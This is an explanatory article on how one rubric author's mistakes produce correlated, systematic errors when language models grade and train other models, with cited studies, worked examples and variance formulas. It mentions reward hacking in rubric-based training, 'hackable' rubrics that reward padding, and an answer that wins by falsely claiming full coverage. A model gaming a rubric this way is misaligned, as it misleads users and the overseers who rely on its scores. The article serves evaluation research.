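# Correlated grading errors from a single flawed rubric author

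## How does one author's rubric come to grade so many responses?

Rubric-based grading scores a language model's answers against a written list of criteria. Teachers used such lists long before AI developers did. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement, where a rubric turns a grader's unstated sense of quality into explicit standards that another grader can apply. In many current systems, one language model writes the list and another applies it, and developers use the scores both to compare models and to train them. When many scores depend on one list, a mistake in the list affects all of them, which makes the grading errors correlated.

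Developers turned to rubrics because most questions have no answer key. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives scores and shifts toward whatever scored well, suits tasks that a program can check, such as arithmetic or code. No program can check advice about a foot that turns red after ankle surgery. The simplest substitute for a program is a second model that rates each answer from 1 to 10.

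*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared bare ratings with rubrics by training copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and testing them on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The copy trained with bare ratings scored 23.9%, the one trained with model-written rubrics 35.9%, and the one trained with human-written rubrics 34.8%. These results give a developer little reason to pay experts to write rubrics for every prompt. However, the model writing the rubrics had a reference answer to work from, and without one the score fell to 32.0%.

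### From prompt to score

The rubric author is the model or person that writes the criteria and sets their weights. Gunjal and colleagues gave the author model a prompt and its reference answer, and asked it for 7 to 20 criteria, each labeled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a common error to avoid). One of their medical prompts is about how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The two heaviest of its seven criteria require a particular formula and a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents, a figure taken directly from the reference answer.

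The developer then stores the rubric beside its prompt. Gunjal and colleagues call the stored lists "reusable reward functions", and reuse is the normal practice. According to Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, methods that write a separate rubric for each prompt typically settle on a single fixed version and don't measure how uncertain it is. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes one exception, in which a model keeps comparing fresh answers with control answers during training and extracts new criteria from the differences. This method adds the new criteria to the score but keeps the stored ones.

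The question "At what temperature does water boil at 3,000 metres?" is simple enough to check by hand. Colorado State University Extension's *High Altitude Food Preparation* (2018) gives 193 °F, or about 89.4 °C, for 10,000 feet (3,048 metres), so "about 90 °C" is right. Water boils at a lower temperature there because the thinner air exerts a pressure of 10.2 pounds per square inch, compared with 14.7 at sea level. According to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), boiled food therefore cooks at a lower temperature and takes longer.

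A sound rubric for this question might have four criteria whose weights add up to 10. Suppose a model answers, "Water boils at about 90 °C at 3,000 metres, because the air pressure is lower there."

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the boiling point as about 90 °C | 4 | yes | 4 |
| Names lower air pressure as the cause | 3 | yes | 3 |
| Notes that food takes longer to cook | 2 | no | 0 |
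| States the unit of temperature | 1 | yes | 1 |

The marks in the third column come from the judge, the model that decides whether a response meets each criterion (called a "verifier" in some papers). In *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project that built rubrics for about 110,000 prompts, the judge receives the conversation and one criterion and returns a short explanation with a verdict of true or false. A criterion with several parts counts as met only if the response satisfies every part. If the criterion lists examples after "such as", the response need not contain them all. The instructions cover how to read a criterion in some detail but include no step for checking whether the criterion is correct.

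The score is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here *w_k* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *s_k* is 1 if the judge marks it met and 0 if not. The answer above earns (4 + 3 + 0 + 1) / 10 = 0.8. Everything in it is true, but it loses a fifth of the marks for leaving out cooking. The question doesn't mention cooking, but the rubric's author thought it was worth two points.

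Systems differ in how they turn a rubric into a score. *RubricArmor* (2026) weights all criteria equally, so the score is the fraction of criteria met. Some rubrics also contain criteria for things a response should avoid. Li and colleagues dropped these after their 14-billion-parameter model scored 66.2 on HealthBench without penalties and 63.2 with them, a difference they attributed to the judge's poor accuracy on negative criteria. In the best-performing variant from Gunjal and colleagues, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating, without a formula. This gives the judge more room to depart from the weights, but it still grades every response against the same criteria.

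### From score to training

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on such scores. The model in training is the policy, and each response sampled from it is a rollout. A common training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical reasoning. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, usually about as large as the policy, to predict what score to expect. GRPO saves that expense. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt, scores them all, and uses the group's own average as the expected score. Each rollout then gets an advantage, a number that sets the direction and strength of its push:

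$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Every token (word or word fragment) in a rollout receives the same advantage. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

Four rollouts for the boiling question might come out as follows, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.34.

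| Rollout | Criteria met | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, cause and cooking time | all four | 1.0 | +1.18 |
| The answer in the table above | all but cooking | 0.8 | +0.59 |
| "About 90 °C." | temperature, unit | 0.5 | −0.29 |
| "100 °C, the same as anywhere." | unit | 0.1 | −1.47 |

"About 90 °C" is a correct reply to the question, but training makes it less likely because other replies in its group scored higher. In a weaker group, training would have made the same reply more likely. The calculation uses only the rubric's scores and how they differ within the group, not any outside standard of quality.

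*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that a group of rollouts whose scores barely differ contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of its answers are wrong. Subtracting the group's mean score also removes any amount that all the rollouts share. All four rollouts for the boiling question state the unit, so that criterion adds a tenth to each score and makes no difference to the advantages.

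Comparing rollouts within a group is also a practical reason to use one rubric per prompt. If each rollout were graded against its own rubric, a high score could mean either a better answer or an easier rubric.

### How far one rubric and one author reach

A single rubric grades every response to its prompt, and training samples many responses per prompt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 rollouts per prompt and went through their prompts five times, so each rubric graded 80 responses in one run. That makes about a million graded responses per run for the 12,519 medical training prompts and nearly 1.6 million for the 19,806 science prompts. Li and colleagues sampled 8 rollouts per prompt for up to five passes, so each rubric graded as many as 40 responses.

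Rubrics are also reused across training runs. Mahmoud and colleagues, at Scale AI, took theirs from RubricHub, which a team led by the car maker Li Auto had built. They trained on each set of prompts twice, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one, using the same criteria both times.

The same author can also write many rubrics. For the dataset of Gunjal and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for all 20,166 medical prompts, about 155,000 criteria, and OpenAI's o3-mini wrote about 150,000 criteria for 20,625 science prompts. An author's habits will recur many times in a dataset of that size.

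Much of a rubric's shape seems to be settled before the author reads the question, judging by the published counts. In the medical set, 31% of criteria are Essential, 34% Important, 22% Optional and 13% Pitfall. In the science set, the shares are 28%, 35%, 22% and 15%. Questions about diagnosis and quantum mechanics have little in common, so the similarity probably comes from the design rules that Gunjal and colleagues applied to both sets, or from tendencies that two models from one company share. The counts cannot separate those explanations.

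RubricHub is a partial exception because it merges drafts from several models to offset what Li and colleagues call the "perspective bias" of any single model. But it still applies one set of instructions to the merged rubrics for all of its about 110,000 prompts.

The boiling question shows why the two kinds of reuse need separate treatment. A wrong temperature in its rubric would cause every answer to that prompt to be misgraded but wouldn't affect other prompts. The cooking criterion, however, could come from a habit of asking for a practical consequence whether or not the user wanted one, and an author with that habit will do the same for questions about antibiotics and solvents. The habit is sometimes useful, since potatoes do take longer to boil at 3,000 metres and a cook there should know it, but where it is a fault, it affects thousands of prompts.

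### Author error, judge noise and systematic error

An author error is a wrong, missing or badly weighted criterion in the rubric. Judge noise is judging error that varies independently from one grading to the next, as when a judge overlooks a remark about cooking time on one reading and catches it on another. A systematic error recurs in the same direction whenever a response has a particular feature.

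The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that stays constant, or varies predictably, when someone repeats a measurement. The rest is random error. A stored rubric does not change between gradings, so an error its author made is systematic wherever the judge applies the criteria as written.

Some judge errors are systematic too. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges repeatedly gave credit for a two-part criterion when the response satisfied only one part. To separate judge errors from rubric errors, they compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger judges using the same rubric, so any difference in grades came from the judge. They also compared judges that saw the rubric with rubric-free judges, which assess responses as a whole. When strong judges prefer one response with the rubric and the other without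 it, the rubric is probably at fault.

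## What mistakes do rubric authors make, and how often?

A rubric author can write a false or irrelevant criterion, leave out one that matters, or give a sound one the wrong weight or threshold.

One user asked for generic Java code to convert SQL queries into MongoDB queries and "to handle all the cases", which is unrealistic. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the rubrics that human annotators and a model wrote for this request. The annotators required an answer to admit that it couldn't cover every case and to state which queries its code supports. The model treated full coverage as mandatory and required a specific parsing library and design pattern, neither of which the user had mentioned. These misdirected criteria reversed the verdict, so the judge preferred a partial converter that claimed to handle everything over an honest answer with working code for a subset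 of cases.

Another request in the same benchmark, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", gives no interest rate. The annotators' criteria required an answer to point out the missing rate, ask for it, and avoid calculating from a guess. The model's rubric checked only the arithmetic. An answer that assumed 3% passed, while one that asked for the rate failed because it contained no number.

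*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a badly set threshold. A criterion from the data company Surge AI required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge flagged "his heart". The rubric author had a reasonable requirement in mind but had not said how much repetition counts, and fixed the criterion by specifying the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds.

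Wrong weights can do as much damage as wrong criteria. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a memo that must recommend whether to freeze a project for external review. The bad rubric in this example gives 5 points each for the filename, one measured figure and clear headings, but only 1 point for the right recommendation. A memo that recommends the wrong thing can still score 15 out of 16.

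### One misreading, many bad criteria

When an author gets a single criterion wrong, the other criteria limit the effect on the score. If the boiling-point rubric had specified the wrong unit, the score would have changed by a tenth. Misreading the request is worse because it affects every criterion.

Mehta and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. An author who takes "improve my Spanish" at face value will write criteria for a beginner, perhaps common words, basic grammar and easy practice sentences. A reply that polished the user's summary and suggested more precise economic vocabulary would fail all of them. Changing the weights wouldn't help, since no criterion rewards the better reply. Mehta and colleagues don't estimate how common this mistake is. As a precaution, rubric authors at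 Surge AI read several model responses and restate in their own words what the user wants and why before they write any criteria.

The SQL and savings rubrics went wrong in a similar way, because the model accepted a faulty request as it stood.

Sometimes an author doesn't choose between two readings of a task and writes criteria for both. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) reproduces a rubric that the small model Qwen3-8B wrote for code that finds the elements two arrays share without using extra data structures. The model wrote that storing the results in a list might break the rule but "may be acceptable". It then wrote one criterion requiring a result list and another forbidding it. Every answer satisfies exactly one of the two, so if they have equal weights, the pair adds the same amount to every score and doesn't help separate good code from bad.

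### Nine failure modes

Aich and colleagues, most of them at Snorkel AI, sorted rubric faults into a taxonomy called RIFT. They started with 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models, and had three experts criticise each one. GPT-5.2 grouped the first batch of criticisms into candidate failure modes. The experts then revised these modes over four rounds, until they found no new ones in new rubrics.

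The taxonomy divides its nine modes by whether a fault makes grades inconsistent (reliability) or makes them measure the wrong thing (content validity). The last column below regroups them by the three kinds of author error. Aich and colleagues made up most of the examples to define the boundaries of each mode.

| Failure mode | Example | Kind of author error |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | A haiku about winter must include five academic citations | Wrong or misdirected |
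| Rigid | Code for reading a data file must use one named library, though others would do | Wrong or misdirected |
| Hackable | Full marks for ten pros and ten cons, with no check that they are relevant | Wrong or misdirected |
| Missing criteria | The task asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone and grammar | Missing |
| Ungrounded verification | "Totals are correct" for 30 invoices, with no totals to check against | Missing answer key |
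| Miscalibrated weighting | 5 points for the filename, 1 for the recommendation | Weight |
| Redundant criteria | Separate points for "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and "easy to understand" | Weight, since one quality counts three times |
| Non-atomic | A single 10-point item for a summary that is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging | Threshold, since partial success earns nothing |
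| Subjective language | "Clear and sufficiently detailed" | Threshold, which the judge must supply |

The effects of some of these faults depend on the judge. A vague phrase like "sufficiently detailed" adds noise if the judge reads it differently each time, but causes systematic error if the judge has a fixed preference for long answers. A criterion that demands citations in a haiku, however, pushes scores in one direction whichever judge applies it.

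To test whether different faults change a rubric in distinguishable ways, Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics, half for professional work tasks and half for command-line computing tasks. They produced 720 damaged versions and measured each on 17 numerical signals, such as how relevant its criteria are to the task. A simple classifier using the changes in those signals identified the fault correctly 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the task and the rubric and identified the fault directly, was correct 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as healthy and missed all 60 cases of ungrounded verification. Error rates based on one model's reading of a rubric therefore deserve some suspicion. However, the classifier had the advantage of comparing each damaged rubric with its clean original, which a developer checking a new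 rubric would not have.

### How often models write bad criteria

Kawabata and Sugawara labelled the faults in 160 rubrics by hand, without knowing which model had written each one. Qwen3-8B wrote 80 of them, and a version of the same model that they had trained to write more helpful rubrics wrote the other 80. One rubric could have several faults.

| Fault | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
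| Ambiguous (only abstract questions such as "Is it accurate?") | 33.8% | 5.0% |
| Irrelevant criteria | 26.3% | 12.5% |
| Missing key constraints | 21.3% | 10.0% |
| Over-constrained | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| Contradictory | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| No error | 35.0% | 52.5% |

About two thirds of the original model's rubrics had at least one fault. The sample was only 80 rubrics, so the figure for missing constraints could easily be nine percentage points higher or lower. Qwen3-8B is a small model, and a stronger one would probably do better, but it had seen both of the answers its rubric would compare, an advantage many rubric authors lack. The rubrics had no weights, so the count doesn't cover weighting errors. As the model learned in training to write sharper criteria, it also more often demanded things that the prompt had not asked for.

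RubricBench compares generated rubrics with human ones, criterion by criterion. For 1,147 pairs of answers, two annotators independently wrote criteria from the instruction alone, and a senior reviewer kept those on which they agreed. Zhang and colleagues then tested five published methods for generating rubrics. The worst method recovered 26.3% of the human criteria and the best recovered 53.8%, though the best method starts from broad criteria that people wrote.

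These recall figures look far worse than the 21.3% in the hand count because they measure something different. Kawabata and Sugawara checked whether a rubric lacked something important, while Zhang and colleagues measured what share of a reference list reappeared in the model's rubric. A model can leave out a listed criterion without ruining the rubric.

The same caution applies to criteria that match nothing on the human list. Zhang and colleagues call the share of such criteria the "hallucination rate", and it ranged from 54.1% to 76.2%. Most human lists had four to six items, while three of the five methods wrote 13 or more on average, so many criteria were bound to go unmatched, and some of those may be good.

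Ratings of how necessary each criterion was to the request give a fairer comparison. Of 732 model-written criteria, 17.9% received the lowest rating, nearly twice the rate for the 574 human-written ones (10.1%). Some criteria were both strict and unnecessary, including 13.7% of the model's and 8.4% of the humans'.

### Weights in expert rubrics

Aich and colleagues tested expert-written weights with a method from educational and occupational testing. Each member of a panel of *N* experts votes on whether a criterion is essential. A formula called the content validity ratio then turns the votes for criterion *i* into a number between −1 and 1:

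$$\text{CVR}_i = \frac{n_i - N/2}{N/2}$$

Here *n_i* is the number of experts who call the criterion essential. The researchers then used a rank correlation to check whether the weights rank the criteria in the same order as the panel. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and −1 means it is reversed.

Suppose five experts vote on which criteria in the boiling-point rubric are essential. The temperature gets five votes, the cause four, the unit two and the cooking time one, which gives ratios of 1, 0.6, −0.2 and −0.6. The rubric's weights of 4, 3, 1 and 2 put the criteria in nearly the same order, so the rank correlation between ratios and weights is 0.8. If the author had swapped the weights of temperature and cooking time, it would be −0.4. An answer with the wrong temperature that met every other criterion would then score 0.8, while the correct reply "about 90 °C" would score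 0.3.

In the 60 expert rubrics, the average correlation between the rubric authors' weights and the panel's ratings was only 0.195. In 12 of them, the panel gave every criterion the same rating, which left no order to compare. Ten of the other 48 had a negative correlation, meaning that their authors generally gave more weight to criteria the panel considered less essential.

However, GPT-5.5 simulated the panel by playing five specialists it had invented from the task description alone. The rubrics' authors were experts, so the panel may be wrong where the two disagree. Five votes also give a coarse scale, so a short rubric can come out slightly negative by chance. The finding is a reason to check expert weights, but it doesn't establish that a fifth of expert rubrics have them inverted.

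For each rubric, the researchers also calculated how much of the score an answer could keep after failing the lowest-weighted criterion that the panel considered essential. The average was 95%. Bad weights are one possible explanation, but a rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria would give the same figure.

### Errors that no criterion covers

The best evidence on missing criteria comes from medicine. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted clinical errors in otherwise unchanged answers and checked whether the rubric score fell. The 13 types of error included a wrong dose, a missed contraindication and advice to wait when the patient needs urgent care. OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. Two models had to agree that an error type suited an answer before a third inserted it, and automatic checks confirmed that the edit was small and the error present.

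Twelve reviewers with clinical backgrounds, including doctors and medical students, then judged a sample of 117 pairs. In 80.3% of their reviews, they said the error would change diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers of each pair agreed 69% of the time. They disagreed most about errors such as overconfidence, which can mislead a patient without changing what a doctor would do.

Farrow and colleagues scored the original and damaged versions of each answer with the rubrics from three medical benchmarks. On all three, the most common result was a tie. They reported the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting a tie as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. HealthBench did best at 0.599, which means the share of pairs the original won was only about 20 percentage points larger than the share it lost. HealthBench Professional, which has about 2 criteria per question compared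 with more than 11 in HealthBench, was close to 0.5.

Rubrics caught some types of error far more often than others. On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher in a majority of pairs for only three of the 13 types. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors caught least often, although the clinicians strongly agreed that they could change treatment. A rubric author can foresee that an answer might fail to send a patient to hospital, but it is harder to foresee that it might give the right drug at a hundred times the right dose, because almost any number in an answer could be wrong.

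A separate test with 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers points to the same cause. Farrow and colleagues took very specific rubrics, written with access to background facts for each question, and removed the criteria that checked those facts. On the hardest pairs, the measure fell from 0.792 to 0.662 and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

For a subset of HealthBench, they also added the missing criteria, one for each of their error types. The judge then caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence, 86.4% of cases where the answer sent a patient to emergency care unnecessarily, and 61.8% of treatment errors. These are large gains, but the researchers knew which errors they had planted, whereas a rubric author normally doesn't know which errors to expect. With the new criteria, judges also often marked genuine studies as fabricated, particularly studies that had appeared after the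 judge's training data ended. Adding a criterion can therefore create a new systematic error, in this case against answers that cite recent research.

A search-based check had a similar problem. Farrow and colleagues applied it to 380 pairs of answers that the rubric had scored equally. It split each answer into factual claims and searched for evidence online. It found and rejected the planted error in about 78% of the pairs, but it also rejected at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the original answers, so some of those rejections may have been correct.

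### What bad rubrics cost a judge

A rubric with errors can be worse than no rubric. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs of answers from the benchmark JudgeBench, asking it to pick the better answer in each. GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with rubrics it had written itself.

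Chen and colleagues cite this drop in their survey as evidence that rubrics below a certain quality do harm. The numbers are correct, but they apply to rubrics that the author wrote from the prompt alone. Shen and colleagues also tested rubrics whose author had first read eight sample responses. They used a second benchmark, PPE, which is built from human votes on chatbot answers, and repeated everything with Llama 3.1 405B as both author and judge.

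| Judge and benchmark | No rubric | Rubric from the prompt alone | Rubric after reading sample responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 55.6% | 42.9% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 67.1% | 55.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 57.4% | 41.5% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | 66.9% | 56.7% | 65.9% |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered accuracy in all four settings, by 10 to 16 points. Rubrics written after reading sample responses recovered most of that loss, but they beat using no rubric in only one setting.

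Accuracy below 50% on a choice between two answers suggests that the rubrics misled the judge, though ties could be part of the explanation. In this method, the judge prefers the answer with the higher total, so generic criteria that both answers meet make no difference. If a tie counts as a wrong answer, a rubric's accuracy could fall below 50% without the rubric favoring the worse answer.

The same experiments give a rough idea of how much weights matter. Shen and colleagues built a longer rubric by splitting broad criteria into narrower ones and removing any that were redundant or favoured a weaker model's answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench using this rubric was 70.0% with equal weights, 72.4% with weights chosen by a model, and 73.3% with weights that corrected for overlap between criteria. Better weights raised accuracy by about 3 points in this test, while writing the criteria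 after reading responses had raised it by nearly 24.

In RubricBench, Zhang and colleagues found that prompt-only rubrics written by the judge itself raised the accuracy of all seven models they tested, by 1.6 to 19 points. The choice of pairs probably explains much of the difference, because RubricBench favours hard cases, including many in which the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. GPT-4o-mini was right only 40.2% of the time without a rubric, so even a mediocre checklist that drew its attention away from appearances could help.

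Kawabata and Sugawara's results fall in between. A randomly chosen rubric written by Qwen3-8B hardly changed that model's accuracy as a judge, which was 62.4% with the rubric and 61.0% without one. But on 300 pairs that had both a good and a bad rubric, the good ones raised accuracy to 74.7% and the bad ones lowered it to 49.3%. GPT-5 had sorted the rubrics into good and bad partly by how well they separated the better answer from the worse, so some of that gap comes from the sorting itself.

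Human criteria did much better than any of these. The seven models in RubricBench scored 22 to 28 points higher with the annotators' rubrics than with their own. The gain was similar for models from several developers, although that doesn't show that they all make the same mistakes. Asking one model for more rubrics didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, but 64.5% with just two criteria drawn at random from the human list.

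## Why does regrading not average the mistake away?

A judge may give the same answer different scores on different trials, so developers often grade each answer several times and combine the results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single trial agreed 86.6% of the time with the judge's majority verdict over 50 trials. Reaching 90% agreement took about 3 trials, and 95% took 11. Repeated grading therefore moves a score toward the judge's average, which is still wrong if the judge is faithfully applying a wrong criterion.

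### What an average keeps

Write the score that judge *j* gives to response *i* as

$$X_{ij} = q_i + b_i + e_{ij}$$

Here *q_i* is the true quality of the response. The rubric error *b_i* is the amount by which a perfectly accurate application of this rubric would misstate that quality. The judge noise *e_ij* averages zero. If *J* judges grade each response and the developer averages their scores, the variance of the error (the square of its standard deviation) is

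$$\text{Var}(b) + \frac{s^2}{J}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the judge noise. The rubric error has no subscript *j*, because every judge reads the same criteria, so *J* divides only the second term.

Suppose the rubric error has a standard deviation of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge noise one of 0.20.

| Judges | Variance from the rubric | Variance from judge noise | Standard deviation of the total error |
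|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.224 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.141 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.112 |
| Unlimited | 0.01 | 0 | 0.100 |

Adding three judges cuts the error by more than a third. Adding twelve more cuts the remaining error by about a fifth, and no number of judges brings it below 0.10.

The formula measures only how much the rubric error varies between responses, so an error that is the same for every response contributes nothing to the result.

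### Three faulty rubrics for one question

The sound rubric for the boiling question weights temperature, cause, cooking time and unit at 4, 3, 2 and 1. Suppose its author had written "States 100 °C", the boiling point at sea level, as the temperature criterion.

If every response correctly says 90 °C, every response loses 4 points. Scores of 10, 8 and 5 become 6, 4 and 1, with the same order and gaps. But if one response says 100 °C and meets the other three criteria, it scores 10/10, while a fully correct response scores 6/10. A better judge doesn't help, because applying the criterion accurately produces the wrong scores.

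Badly chosen weights can do similar harm even when all four criteria are correct. The last column of this table keeps the correct criteria but gives the temperature 1 point and the others 3 each.

| Response | Sound rubric | "States 100 °C" | Weights 1, 3, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 °C, cause, cooking time, unit | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 90 °C, cause, unit | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| "About 90." | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 °C, cause, cooking time, unit | 6 | 10 | 9 |

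Under the bad weights, the wrong answer beats the bare right one 9 to 1, but it already led 6 to 4 under the sound rubric. The bad weights also reverse a ranking that the sound rubric got right, moving the correct response that omits cooking time from 2 points ahead of the wrong one to 2 points behind.

A missing criterion is harder to notice. Suppose a response meets all four criteria but adds that a spoonful of salt will bring the boiling point back up to 100 °C. That is false, since a spoonful in a pot raises it by only a fraction of a degree. The response still scores 10/10, the same as it would without the false claim. If the author had added a 2-point criterion against false claims, the response would score 10/12 with the claim and 12/12 without it. If no response in a group contains a false claim, leaving that criterion out doesn't change their ranking.

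In each case, the mistaken criterion, weight, or gap is the same for every response, but its effect depends on what the response says. The standard deviation of the rubric error therefore depends on the responses as well as the rubric. For the "States 100 °C" rubric, it is zero in a group where every response says 90 °C and about 0.35 across the four responses in the table.

A constant error doesn't affect rankings, but it can matter for other uses. With a pass mark of 7 out of 10, the "States 100 °C" rubric would fail every correct response. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*. They wrote reports on the security of 12 simulated cloud systems, 24 correct and 48 with a planted flaw, and kept the reports fixed while changing the rubrics and judges. A report passed only if it met every check.

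Six hand-written checks per system passed between 95.8% and 100% of the correct reports, depending on which of three judges applied them. Twelve checks written by Claude Opus 5.5 passed between 0% and 4.2%. Nearly all the model's checks that failed a correct report required something the task did not, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. The comparison favors the hand-written checks, because their author had also planted the flaws. Small faults also add up because a report must pass every check. Ten checks that each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports would together pass only about 60% of them, if their mistakes were independent. Still, changing the rubric moved the pass rate by more than 90 points, compared with a few points for changing the judge.

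### How large are the two errors in practice?

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, measured both parts of the error on the same material. In their system, one model explores a code repository and writes weighted criteria for a bug fix, and another grades proposed fixes against those criteria without running any code. They call the gap between the rubric and the task's real requirements "item-sampling error" and the grading model's mistakes "rating error".

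Researchers graded four fixes for each of 100 tasks, scoring every fix five times against one rubric. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.020, and 275 of the 400 fixes got the same score every time. The researchers then had the same author model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, write three rubrics for each task. The standard deviation between those rubrics was 0.081, about four times as large. Together, the two sources of variation give a standard deviation of roughly 0.084 for one grading with one rubric. Unlimited regrading would only reduce that to 0.081.

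Most of this variation changed the four fixes' scores by different amounts. When the judge regraded with the same rubric, the fixes kept exactly the same order in 63 of the 100 tasks. When it used a different rubric by the same author, the order matched in only 33 to 37.

The figure of 0.081 probably understates the rubric error. It measures how far three drafts by one author differ, so a mistake the author makes in all three adds nothing to it.

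Other evidence also suggests that the worked example, with its judge noise of 0.20, overstates how much regrading helps. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six model configurations grade answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, three times each. A judge's scores for the same answer had a standard deviation between 0.026 and 0.080, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores and differences between the judges explained 0.2%, so adding judges would have removed little noise.

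Lin kept the rubrics fixed, so these percentages don't show whether the rubrics were right. Lin checked that separately by submitting each question's official answer and a blank sheet. The official answers averaged 99.0% of full marks, and the blank sheets always scored zero. This check catches judges who misapply the official answer, but not errors in the official answer itself.

That gap matters because the judges relied almost entirely on the official answer. When Lin removed the detailed criteria and kept the official answer, reliability did not measurably change (0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 without the criteria). When Lin removed the answer as well, reliability fell to 0.628. A wrong official answer would therefore probably have misled all six judges.

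The same pattern holds for the deliberately damaged rubrics that Aich and colleagues built. In their main test, GPT-5.5 rated the criteria of misaligned, rigid and hackable rubrics as much less essential than those of the clean originals. When they repeated the ratings with two Claude models and a Gemini model, the ratings fell by similar amounts. Changing the rater did not remove the fault because it was in the rubrics.

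### When the judges' errors are not independent

The term *s*²/*J* assumes that judges make their errors independently, and they often don't. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports how strongly errors correlate when a developer polls the same model several times. On the benchmark LLMBar the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. If judge errors share a correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average is

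$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right)$$

With the standard deviations from the worked example and a correlation of 0.7 between judges, going from one judge to sixteen reduces the total error from 0.224 to 0.197. Sixteen independent judges would reduce it to 0.112. These figures are only an illustration, because the correlations come from right-or-wrong verdicts rather than rubric scores. The part of a judge's error that repeats is systematic, so it belongs beside the rubric error in the formula, where it is not divided by *J*.

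Using different models as judges helps only to a limited extent, because they often make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave several judges the same criterion texts and compared their verdicts with human labels. One judge, Jev, is a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no explanation, so its errors might have differed from those of ordinary language models. But when three language models graded the cases on which Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of their verdicts matched Jev's, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent.

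Some of that overlap may come from wrong human labels. These will account for some of the cases where a judge disagrees with the label most confidently, and there the judges would be right to agree with each other. Shared wording could also contribute, since every judge read the same texts, but the experiment didn't vary the wording.

Judge errors can also cluster on particular criteria. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade 180 short science answers against checklists with known correct verdicts. Five of the 130 checklist lines (4%) accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors (29%). Zhu suggests rewriting the lines where errors cluster, which implies that a criterion's wording can affect how often judges misread it.

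### How educational measurement treats the same problem

A pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, the essay topic and who marks it. Classical test theory puts everything except the pupil's ability into a single error term. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set out in a 1972 book, gives each source of error its own term. Brennan (1992), in the teaching module *Generalizability Theory*, calls each source a facet, a set of similar measurement conditions such as raters or essay prompts.

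Suppose every person *p* does the same *n_t* tasks, and the same *n_r* raters mark all the work. The error variance that affects how people compare with one another is

$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2(pt)}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2(pr)}{n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2(ptr)}{n_t n_r}$$

The first term covers people who do better on some tasks than on others, the second covers raters who favour different people, and the third covers what remains. Adding raters shrinks the second and third terms but not the first.

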